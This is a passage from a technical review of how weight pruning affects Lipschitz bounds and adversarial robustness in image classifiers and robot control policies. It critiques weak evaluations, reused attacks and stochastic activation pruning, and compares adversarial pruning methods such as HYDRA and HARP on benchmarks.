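| Output weight −2 removed | 3 | √2 · 3 ≈ 4.24 |
| Whole second unit removed | 3 | 1 · 3 = 3.00 |

Magnitude pruning would remove the −2 before the 3. The bound then falls by 17% while the true slope triples. If the output were the force a robot applies, a sensor error of 0.1 would change the force by 0.3 instead of 0.1. The bound doesn't reflect this increase because it doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. It is calculated as if the second unit added to the first, when the second unit counteracts it.

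Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose. They give a tighter one, based on the network's slope at each state, but note that pruning does not necessarily lower this second bound.

Measurements on trained networks show how loose norm products can be. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) examines a small MNIST network that kept its test accuracy after magnitude pruning removed 95% of its weights. The norm product for one of its outputs was 691.5, while better methods placed the true Lipschitz constant between 84.2 and 88.3. For the much larger ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, Khromov and Singh (2023) report in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that the norm product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they measured on real images. On a two-dimensional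 problem that they could sample densely, the steepest slope was 144, close to the 136 measured on the training data and far below the norm product of 389. With a gap as large as ResNet-50's, the bound could fall a millionfold without the network becoming any less sensitive.

The intuition is more reliable for untrained networks, whose weights are random and have not been trained to cancel one another. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) studies very wide ReLU networks with random weights. If a share s of the weights is pruned at random, the remaining weights must be multiplied by 1/√(1 − s) to restore the original sensitivity. Without this rescaling, removing half the weights from each of ten layers would make the network about 32 times less sensitive.

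### Sensitivity is only half of what protects a decision

Those random networks would not be any harder to fool. They have no constant terms, so their output is the slope at the input times the input, and the scores shrink along with the slope. An attacker therefore doesn't have to move the scores as far to change the answer.

In 2018, Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, based their analysis of pruning on an earlier result that takes both quantities into account. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival class. If L is the Lipschitz constant of that difference near the input, the decision cannot change as long as the attack is smaller than

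margin / L

With several rival classes, the smallest of these ratios applies. Suppose the margin is 2 and L is 4, so the decision is safe against changes smaller than 0.5. Halving every weight in the last layer halves the margin to 1 and L to 2, so the ratio is still 0.5. The norm product also halves, but the network makes the same decisions on every input, attacked or not.

Actual pruning can even reduce the ratio of margin to sensitivity while making the network less sensitive. In the six-weight network, an attacker who pushes the two pixels in opposite directions can move the score by up to 6.05 per unit of change. Removing the weight −0.05 lowers this to 6. For the class A image, the smallest successful L∞ attack grows slightly, from 0.329 to 0.333. For the class B image, it shrinks from 0.139 to 0.133 because the margin falls from 0.84 to 0.80, which is proportionally more than the fall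 in sensitivity. A norm bound cannot show this because it does not include margins.

### The 2018 case for moderate sparsity

Guo and colleagues started with linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results to get a score. An L∞ attack can shift this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A classifier with a few well-chosen weights can keep that shift small relative to its margin. They found no such advantage against L₂ attacks, because the best weights follow the difference between the average images of the two classes, which usually involves many pixels. On MNIST, pruning a classifier for ones and sevens made it more robust to L∞ attacks but slightly less robust to L₂ attacks.

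The linear argument is still useful. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that a small classifier resisted white-box and black-box attacks better when its inputs were sparse linear features rather than dense ones. However, that method uses sparse features from the start instead of pruning a trained network.

For deep networks, Guo and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant falls as sparsity rises. The theorem assumes that pruning removes each weight at random, whereas real pruning methods choose which weights to remove. The bound decreases because of the chance that pruning switches off every neuron in the last hidden layer. Such a network gives the same output for every input, so it is insensitive to changes in the input but useless.

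Their experiments give more direct support. They took two small MNIST networks and two deeper CIFAR-10 networks, repeatedly removed the third of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, and retrained after each round. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell, sometimes sharply and before clean accuracy had dropped. They also tested two extremely sparse networks from an earlier pruning study that Guo led. DeepFool, the L₂ attack in the table, searches for the smallest change to an input that causes a mistake.

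| MNIST network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average L₂ change needed by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Whether the sparse LeNet-300-100 is more robust than the dense one depends on which of the two attacks is used. FGSM is the weaker test because gradient masking can make its results misleading. Guo and colleagues also compared networks that were pruned and then retrained with the original dense ones, so some of the gain at moderate sparsity may come from the extra training. They noted that two other studies from around the same time reached opposite conclusions about pruning and robustness.

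### Fitting the same data with fewer weights

Retraining is one reason why heavy pruning might do harm. It lets the surviving weights grow until the network fits its training data again, and a small network may need steep slopes to do that. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) makes this precise for n training examples with d input values each and a network with p parameters. If the network fits the data so closely that it has memorised some of the noise in the labels, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

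√(nd / p)

Cutting p to a tenth raises this lower limit by a factor of about 3.2. The result doesn't contradict the norm-product argument, which compares a network with a pruned copy whose surviving weights are unchanged. That copy may no longer fit the data.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, extended the law to pruned networks by replacing p with an effective parameter count, which is the number of surviving weights plus the information that the mask carries about the training data. A mask chosen without looking at the data carries no such information, but at 90% sparsity a mask chosen after training can carry up to about 0.47 bits for each original weight. Pruning after training might therefore raise the lower limit by much less than a factor of 3.2.

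The law also depends on strong assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for arbitrary data, in which the limit grows only as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, that expression is about 1.004, so this version gives almost no reason to expect small networks to be fragile.

Sensitivity also depends on how the weights are spread out. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few neurons or directions dominate each layer, which makes the rest easy to remove. They found that these networks were easier to attack, and that adversarial training did not remove the weakness. For example, a layer that stretches two directions by 1 each has the same Frobenius norm (1.41) as a layer that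 stretches one direction by 1.41 and ignores the other, but the second layer gives an attacker a more sensitive direction to exploit. The weakness comes from how training arranges the weights, so it exists before the network is pruned.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, argue that heavy pruning raises a layer's condition number, which cancels the benefit of smaller norms. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the layer can stretch a change in its input. But a high condition number is not dangerous in itself. A layer that preserves the size of changes in one direction and removes changes in another never enlarges a change, even though its condition number is infinite.

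Feng and colleagues tested their explanation on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 95% of the weights removed. Adding a penalty meant to control the condition number raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.6% to 53.5%. But the penalty acts on the Frobenius norm of each layer, so the gain could equally have come from smaller weights.

### Pruning simulated robots during training

Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a running animal. They trained policies with two hidden layers of 256 units and pruned them gradually, starting a quarter of the way through training. Their theorem covers only removing weights from a network whose other weights stay fixed. They point out that later training steps can make the surviving weights larger and raise the bound again. The experiments therefore show how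 pruning affects training but cannot confirm the theorem.

They used four attacks on the policy's observations:

- random changes within the budget
- changes that lower the policy's own estimate of its future reward
- changes that shift its choice of actions as far as possible
- changes guided by a separately learned estimate of how much reward each action will bring.

The study compared random pruning, magnitude pruning, a variant of magnitude pruning that lets removed weights keep learning, and saliency pruning, which estimates each weight's effect from gradients. The baseline was an unpruned policy already trained to resist changed observations. Results are averages over five training runs.

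Pedley and colleagues report up to 25% higher "certified robustness" while keeping at least 95% of the baseline's clean performance. But their experiments measured reward under the four attacks, so the gain is in observed robustness, not proven robustness. On Hopper, pruning helped most against the attack that shifts the choice of actions and the attack that uses a separately learned reward estimate. The benefit was smaller and less consistent against the attack on the policy's own reward estimate.

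They define the best sparsity as the level with the highest average of clean and attacked performance, and report that it is 30–50% for Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah. Their detailed results are much more scattered. Each cell below gives the best sparsity, followed by the average reward under attack as a multiple of the unpruned policy's.

| Pruning method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
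|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 30%, 1.26 | 70%, 1.24 | 90%, 1.23 |
| Magnitude, removed weights keep learning | 90%, 1.22 | 70%, 0.90 | 50%, 1.28 |
| Saliency | 85%, 1.28 | 30%, 1.13 | 85%, 1.26 |
| Random | 90%, 1.33 | 30%, 1.37 | 85%, 1.35 |

Random pruning has the highest robustness on all three robots, although Pedley and colleagues call it the least reliable method. On Walker2d, magnitude pruning does best at 70% sparsity, although they write that robustness collapses beyond 50%. Some of this variation is probably noise from using only five runs. They also appear to have picked the best sparsity using the same results they reported, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

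The worst training runs in Pedley and colleagues' paper do not confirm that the gains are independent of luck, although the paper says they do. In seven of the twelve combinations of robot and method, the worst run earned less reward under attack than the unpruned baseline. For magnitude pruning on Walker2d, it earned about half as much as the baseline.

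## Does ordinary pruning protect a model against adversarial examples?

Pruning for compression gives an ordinarily trained model little or no protection against adversarial examples. Removing half the weights tends to change robust accuracy by a few percentage points in either direction, while removing more than 90% usually makes the model easier to attack. Some studies report large gains, but mostly against weak attacks or attacks computed on the unpruned model and reused on the pruned one.

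### The early disagreement

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, found that pruning made networks more vulnerable. They removed the smallest 98% of the weights from a small MNIST network and fine-tuned the rest. Clean accuracy stayed at 99.0%, but accuracy under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.1 (on a 0-to-1 brightness scale) fell from 70.3% to 47.1%. When they instead removed 75% of the filters, accuracy under the same attack fell to 52.8%. They saw the same pattern in a larger network on CIFAR-10, where removing 94% of the weights lowered accuracy in the mildest FGSM test from 66.1% to 54.9%.

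They also tested the networks with PGD, which reduced accuracy to 0.3% for the unpruned MNIST network and 0.0% for both pruned versions. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.5% and 0.0%. So pruning had made these networks less resistant to FGSM, but an attacker taking more than one step could already fool the unpruned networks on almost every image.

Wang, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*. Over 20 rounds of pruning and retraining, they shrank a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network to a seventh of its size while keeping clean accuracy at about 80%. They then attacked the pruned network directly. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, succeeded on 99.5% of images before pruning and 85.0% after. They also used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats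 FGSM in small steps, to make the network predict a particular wrong class. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, its success rate fell from 63.6% to 25.3%.

These attacks probably weren't working properly. The C&W attack has no fixed budget, so it should almost always succeed if it searches for long enough, but here it stopped after 100 iterations. BIM's success rate against the pruned network fell from 25.3% to 19.3% when its budget rose from 0.1 to 0.25. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so an attack that works properly cannot do worse with it. The success rates may therefore be low because the attacks missed adversarial examples, rather than because there were few to find.

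Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) also report favourable results for pruning in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, but their pruned networks were robust because they combined pruning with adversarial training. Their results for ordinary training don't support the idea that smaller networks are safer. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of five widths without adversarial training and attacked them with PGD at the usual budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The narrowest version of one design classified 0.01% of attacked images correctly, and the widest 0.93%. A second design scored 0.00% at every width.

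### One-step attacks and extra training

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, make the most detailed case that pruning helps without adversarial training. In their main experiments, they scored the filters or layers of CIFAR-10 networks by how closely their outputs relate to the class labels, removed the lowest-scoring ones in one round, and fine-tuned on clean images for 200 epochs. They tested robustness using FGSM attacks with a budget of 8.

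Removing 10% of the filters from ResNet56, a 56-layer network, raised its accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 25.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Removing layers instead added 3.2 points under attack. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points, but VGG16 lost 2.2 points. Jordao and Pedrini did not test PGD. In CIFAR-10 tests by Wang, Ding and colleagues, an unpruned network kept 42.4% accuracy in the hardest FGSM test but only 0.5% under PGD, so a gain of four points under FGSM could disappear under an attack with more steps.

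The extra training could also explain the gain. Jordao and Pedrini compared the pruned, fine-tuned network with the original, but report no result for an unpruned network given the same 200 additional epochs. They also trained the pruned architecture from scratch, for two different lengths of time. These networks beat the original by 3.6 and 1.6 points under FGSM, compared with 3.7 for pruning and fine-tuning. Much of the gain therefore doesn't depend on removing parts from a trained network. It might come from the slightly smaller architecture or from chance differences between training runs.

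In another experiment, they removed one filter at a time from ResNet56 without fine-tuning. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. For about 8%, it raised accuracy under FGSM without lowering clean accuracy. Extra training cannot explain these results, but the counts include increases of any size and again depend on FGSM.

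Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, also pruned without fine-tuning. They removed the smallest weights from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 and attacked the pruned network directly with FGSM. Light pruning made almost no difference to accuracy, with or without an attack, and heavier pruning quickly reduced clean accuracy. They reasoned that an attacker can compute the sparse network's gradient just as easily, and that the attacker's changes to the input still pass through the remaining weights.

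Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed this literature and suggested that retraining is a crucial factor. They pointed out that the two studies they counted as favourable, by Jordao and Pedrini and by Guo and colleagues, both used retraining after pruning but didn't report results for PGD. The missing PGD results are the more serious problem, because retraining doesn't distinguish the favourable studies from the unfavourable ones. Wang, Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks and still found a loss of robustness.

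### Attacks reused from the unpruned model

As with DeepCloak's masks, a pruned network may resist adversarial images made before pruning, even though new ones are just as easy to find. Fine-tuning can add to this effect because it also changes the remaining weights.

Suppose a classifier gives three-pixel images the score 4x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.7, where a positive score means class A. Every pixel has a brightness of 0.6 in class A images and 0.4 in class B images. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weight, 0.5, and fine-tuning then changes the score to 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.2. Both versions classify both kinds of image correctly. The table gives their scores for the class A image under FGSM with a budget of 0.1.

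| Image | Score of original | Score of pruned version |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered: (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Attack computed on the original: (0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | −0.15 (wrong) | 0.20 |
| Attack computed on the pruned version: (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.10 | −0.20 (wrong) |

The pruned version is easier to fool than the original. An attack computed on it needs a budget of just over 0.05, compared with 0.073 for the original. The reused attack has no effect on the pruned version, because lowering x₁ and raising x₂ now cancel out. A researcher who tested only that attack would wrongly conclude that pruning had protected the model.

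The last two rows show that the original network also resists the attack made for the pruned version, so the protection works both ways and comes from the mismatch between the networks. Jordao and Pedrini measured both directions for ResNet56. Each cell gives accuracy under FGSM.

| Attack computed on | Original ResNet56 | Pruned ResNet56 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.6% | 32.7% |
| Pruned | 33.9% | 25.3% |

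They took the 32.7% as further evidence that pruning makes networks more robust. But the unpruned network did better, at 33.9%, against attacks computed on the pruned one. Their MobileNetV2 results were also similar in both directions, at 27.2% and 28.3%.

The gap can be much wider. In experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, C&W attacks succeeded against the pruned network 85.0% of the time when computed on that network, but only 18.6% of the time when reused from the unpruned one. The C&W attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so its examples tend to lie just past the point where the original network changes its answer, and a slight shift of that point makes them harmless.

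In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested pruned models only against attacks computed on unpruned models, and found that pruning had a negligible effect on robustness to these attacks. They trained four well-known image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removed 10 to 50% of the filters in rounds with fine-tuning, and used seven kinds of attack. The threat is realistic because an attacker can often download the public model from which someone made a pruned version. However, these tests don't measure how well the pruned models resist attacks computed directly on them.

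Most of the attacks were also so strong that the comparison could show little difference between pruned and unpruned models. PGD had a budget of 0.3, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. It reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 7.8% before pruning and to between 7.1% and 8.3% after pruning by one of the paper's criteria. Random guessing would give 10%. BIM had a budget of 1, which on that scale would let the attacker replace the image with any other.

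The C&W results did vary, but they rose and fell with clean accuracy. Vora and colleagues limited this attack to 10 iterations, and it failed on most images even for the network it was computed on. ResNet50's clean accuracy was 78.1% before pruning and between 70.4% and 82.0% after it. Accuracy under the C&W attack was nine to ten points below clean accuracy, both before pruning and at every level of pruning. The changes therefore reflect how well each pruned network classified ordinary images and are almost no evidence about its robustness.

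### Small budgets and heavy pruning

At the usual attack budget, ordinarily trained networks get almost every attacked image wrong, so comparing pruned and unpruned versions reveals no difference. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, avoided this problem by choosing budgets small enough for the unpruned network to keep some accuracy. They also set out to follow published rules for testing robustness, and computed every attack on the exact network being tested.

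They pruned four networks in nine ways, removing half of the remaining weights in each round and then retraining. They averaged the results over five training runs. The table covers a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, and pruned by removing the smallest weights across the whole network. PGD took 40 steps and could change each pixel by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale. The C&W attack had an L₂ budget of 20. The Brendel & Bethge attack could change up to 120 pixels by any amount.

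| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W | Brendel & Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 34.8% | 34.5% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 37.7% | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 33.2% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 25.8% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 15.8% | 23.6% | 13.4% |

Pruning can make a model much less robust without lowering its clean accuracy. With about 94% of the weights removed, clean accuracy is slightly higher than before pruning, but accuracy under PGD has fallen by more than half.

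The table also helps reconcile the earlier studies. Jordao and Pedrini pruned lightly and found small gains, while Wang, Ding and colleagues removed 94 to 98% of the weights and found large losses. Merkle and colleagues saw both effects in one network, but the loss was much clearer than the gain. They used 256 test images for ResNet18, so the three-point gain under PGD at 50% sparsity is about eight images. The same pruning brought no gain against the C&W attack at this budget.

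Pruning whole filters did better against the C&W attack, even at high compression. Merkle and colleagues called this result intriguing and left it for further research. However, removing the smallest filters across the network greatly reduced clean accuracy, to 66.6% at the highest compression in the table.

They suggest that light pruning helps because the least important parts of a network contain a disproportionate share of its blind spots. If so, the benefit should shrink as the budget grows. Crawford and colleagues, who define blind spots somewhat differently, found that they matter at a budget of 3 but hardly at all at the usual 8. Merkle and colleagues measured their gains under PGD at budgets of 1 or less, so we can't assume the same gains at 8.

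Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because they assumed that pruning does not cause gradient masking. That assumption can fail. In the six-weight network, pruning one weight stopped FGSM from finding an adversarial example that still existed. PGD found it, so the risk of gradient masking is smaller with the stronger attacks they used, but an attack without gradients would have been a useful check.

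### Stochastic activation pruning

The most instructive failure involves random pruning. The main proposal of Dhillon and colleagues, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), leaves the weights alone and removes some of the activations, with a new random choice each time the network runs. It needs no retraining. In a layer with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, SAP works as follows:

1. Give each activation the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|, so that larger activations are more likely to survive.
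2. Draw r times from these probabilities, allowing repeats, and set every activation that was never drawn to zero.
3. Divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, so that its average value stays the same.

Suppose a layer outputs 3 and 1, and SAP draws twice. Each draw picks the smaller activation with probability 0.25, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. If it survives, SAP scales it up to 1/0.4375 ≈ 2.29. Otherwise, SAP sets it to zero. An attacker computes a gradient under one random choice of activations, but the network then classifies the image under another.

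Dhillon and colleagues applied SAP to ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with repeated FGSM steps of size 1. To account for SAP's randomness, they averaged the gradient over 10 random choices at each step.

| Budget (0–255 scale) | Original network, attacked directly | SAP, attacked directly | SAP, attacks reused from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
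| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At a budget of 4, SAP seems to raise robust accuracy from 31.0% to 76.7%, but the last column shows that the second figure is too high. Attacks reused from the original network lowered accuracy much more than attacks computed on the SAP network itself. An attacker with full access to SAP can also use the reused attacks, so SAP's white-box robust accuracy could not have been above 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the anomaly and explained that attacks on a random network are noisier and take more computation. This means their direct attack was too weak to measure robustness.

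Also in 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported that they had broken SAP, in a paper on defences that appear strong because they give attackers misleading gradients. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) disclosed that they had attacked a faulty, weaker copy of SAP, and that their attack did not work on the correct version. A repaired attack cut the correct version's accuracy to 0.1%. It used backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real defence on the image but replaces a troublesome step with a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient. The 76.7% and the 0.1% may come from tests with different budgets, but an accuracy of 0.1% leaves no useful protection.

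SAP withstood one strong attack only because the attack did not suit the correct version of SAP, and it failed completely against another. Ordinary pruning uses a fixed mask and adds no randomness, so the pruned network's gradients are easier to compute. But any network, however it was produced, can resist one attack and still fail against another.

### A fair attack on a pruned model

These cases suggest several requirements for a test of whether pruning adds robustness:

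- The researcher computes an iterated attack on the final pruned and fine-tuned network. Attacks reused from the unpruned network are a useful addition, and an image counts as robust only if the network withstands both.
- Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. If it levels off or rises, the attack is failing.
- For a network with random parts, the attack averages the gradient over many random choices. An attack without gradients checks for masking in any network.
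- The test covers the usual budget and also smaller ones at which the unpruned network still gets some images right.
- The comparison includes an unpruned network with the same extra training, several training runs, and enough test images to distinguish a gain of two or three points from chance.

None of the experiments above meets all of these requirements, and none used the full AutoAttack on a pruned network that had only ordinary training. Vora and colleagues used a version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack, but they computed the attack on unpruned networks.

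No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that pruning improves robustness under AutoAttack without adversarial training. Feng and colleagues' 2025 AutoAttack results are for adversarially trained networks, which already have some robustness before pruning. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that removing half of such a network without regard to attacks can destroy all of its robustness. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness to begin with, so pruning would have to create nearly all of it.

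## Can a robust model be pruned without losing its robustness?

A robust model can be pruned and keep most of its robustness, at least on small images. The best methods remove 90% of the weights from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network while lowering its robust accuracy by between zero and about four points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, removing the same share lowers robust accuracy by about a fifth. Adversarial training before and after pruning produces the robustness, and the pruning method only has to preserve it.

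### Choosing a mask under attack

Ordinary pruning looks for a mask that keeps the loss low on clean data. Adversarial pruning looks for one that keeps the loss low under attack. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the problem as choosing the mask m that minimises

Σᵢ max L(m ⊙ θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖m‖₀ ≤ k

The maximum is the same as in adversarial training, but the worst change to the input now also depends on the pruning mask, so a method has to recompute the attack as the mask changes.

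The two kinds of pruning can choose different weights. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 4x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure how much brighter than mid-grey each pixel is, and a positive output means class A. A class A image has the values (0.2, 0.3), the attacker's budget is 0.25, and pruning can keep only one weight.

| Weight kept | Output without attack | Output under the worst attack |
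|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 (wrong) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 (right) |

Magnitude pruning would keep the larger weight, which is the better choice on clean data, but keeping the smaller weight is better under attack.

### HYDRA

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, in *HYDRA* (2020), train the choice of mask by gradient descent:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight an importance score, which starts out proportional to the weight itself.
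3. Freeze the weights and train the scores on the adversarial loss. The network runs with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, but every score gets an update, including those of the weights left out.
4. Keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

In step 3, a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is almost always zero. HYDRA therefore computes the gradient as if the mask entry were the score itself. The score of a pruned weight then rises whenever restoring that weight would lower the loss on the attacked image.

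In the two-weight classifier, the scores start at 1 and 0.5 (each weight divided by the larger one), so the first weight stays. The attacker lowers x₁ and ignores x₂, which has no effect while its weight is pruned. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, each update lowers the first score by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.33. After two updates the scores are 0.78 and 1.16, and the second weight replaces the first. The attacker now lowers x₂, which makes the pruned first weight look useful, and two updates later the mask switches back. In this example the mask never stops switching, so the final mask depends on when training stops.

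Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with simpler pruning methods on a VGG-16 network. Before pruning, the network had 51.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 44.9% | 42.1% | 36.5% |
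| Small network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

At 90% sparsity, HYDRA is less than two points better than magnitude pruning, and it does worse than magnitude pruning if its scores start out random. Much of its success there therefore comes from setting the initial scores from the weights' sizes. The learned scores matter more at 99% sparsity, where HYDRA is 7.6 points better than magnitude pruning.

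### HARP

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, let training decide that share as well. Their method, HARP, gives each layer one extra trainable number that sets how much of the layer survives. It then minimises

adversarial loss + γ · max(weights kept / weights allowed − 1, 0)

The second term is a penalty for exceeding the size limit. Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 weights and another of 9,000, and the target is to keep 1,000 in total. HYDRA would keep 100 and 900. HARP can keep 400 and 600 without a penalty if that gives a lower adversarial loss. If it kept 1,500 in total, the penalty would be 0.5γ. HARP raises γ in steps, so that training first favours robustness and later enforces the limit. Each layer must keep at least a tenth of the overall target share, so HARP can't delete a whole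 layer.

Pruning one layer too heavily can ruin a network. When Zhao and Wressnegger used BCS-P to prune VGG-16 to 99.9% sparsity, it left two of the 1,728 weights in the first layer, and the network did no better than guessing. The network pruned with their own method, HARP, had 59.4% accuracy on clean inputs and 32.2% under AutoAttack.

With 99% of the weights removed from ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, learning only HARP's importance scores gave 43.7% robust accuracy under PGD, learning only its layer shares gave 46.6%, and learning both gave 50.4%. A formula called LAMP (layer-wise adaptive magnitude pruning) can instead calculate the layer shares from the sizes of the weights, with very little computation. Adding LAMP's shares to HYDRA raised its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 50.1%, almost level with HARP. With 99.9% of the weights removed, HARP led by 3.5 points.

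The losses are larger on ImageNet. Before pruning, a ResNet-50 had 28.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. HARP kept 22.6% at 90% sparsity and 11.2% at 99%, compared with 19.9% and 10.1% for HYDRA. LAMP's shares made HYDRA worse on this dataset.

### The benchmark

Researchers had tested their adversarial pruning methods on different networks with different attacks, which made the published results hard to compare. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 of these methods and found that only nine of the original evaluations included AutoAttack, though a few of the methods predate it. They then re-ran 11 available implementations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and tested the resulting 168 pruned models with AutoAttack at a budget of 8.

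The table shows robust accuracy for some of the ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. FlyingBird removes and restores weights during adversarial training, so it has no separate unpruned model. MAD uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how much each weight matters under attack. Ye and colleagues' ADMM method pushes weights towards zero during training, then removes the smallest.

| Method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
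|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| ADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Magnitude, LAMP's layer shares | – | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| Magnitude, same share in every layer | – | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |

HARP appears to lose four points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and then nothing more, even when only 1% of the weights remain. A change of training method may explain this pattern better than pruning does. The unpruned network's 81.3% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy exactly match the figures Zhao and Wressnegger report for a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's output under attack. After pruning, clean accuracy is higher, at 83.4%, and robust accuracy is lower. Zhao and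 Wressnegger's unpruned networks also have higher clean and lower robust accuracy when trained with standard adversarial training instead of TRADES. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later used TRADES at every stage, and HARP's robust accuracy was 49.4% before pruning and 49.5% with 90% of the weights removed. HYDRA still lost 2.6 points in that experiment.

The benchmark also showed that many published figures were too high. The largest gap was for TwinRep, which rewrites each weight as a product of two numbers during training. Its paper reported 49.3% under PGD for ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, but Piras and colleagues measured 42.9% under AutoAttack, 6.4 points lower. Some of this gap may come from retraining the model, but most of it probably comes from the change of attack, which also lowers scores for unpruned models. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, an unpruned ResNet-18 scored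 50.1% under ten-step PGD and 45.3% under AutoAttack.

The best method also depends on the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues compared HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird and found HARP the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird around the usual budget of 8, and HYDRA against larger ones. The type of pruning matters too. Removing 90% of the filters instead of 90% of the individual weights lowered HARP from 45.4% to 41.6% and ADMM from 43.7% to 37.3%. TwinRep was the exception, with 44.3%.

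### Does an elaborate method pay off?

Few papers on adversarial pruning compare their method with plain magnitude pruning. Piras and colleagues did, and found that using LAMP's layer shares raised magnitude pruning from 39.7% to 42.2% at 90% sparsity and from 30.0% to 37.0% at 99%, enough to beat some far more complicated methods.

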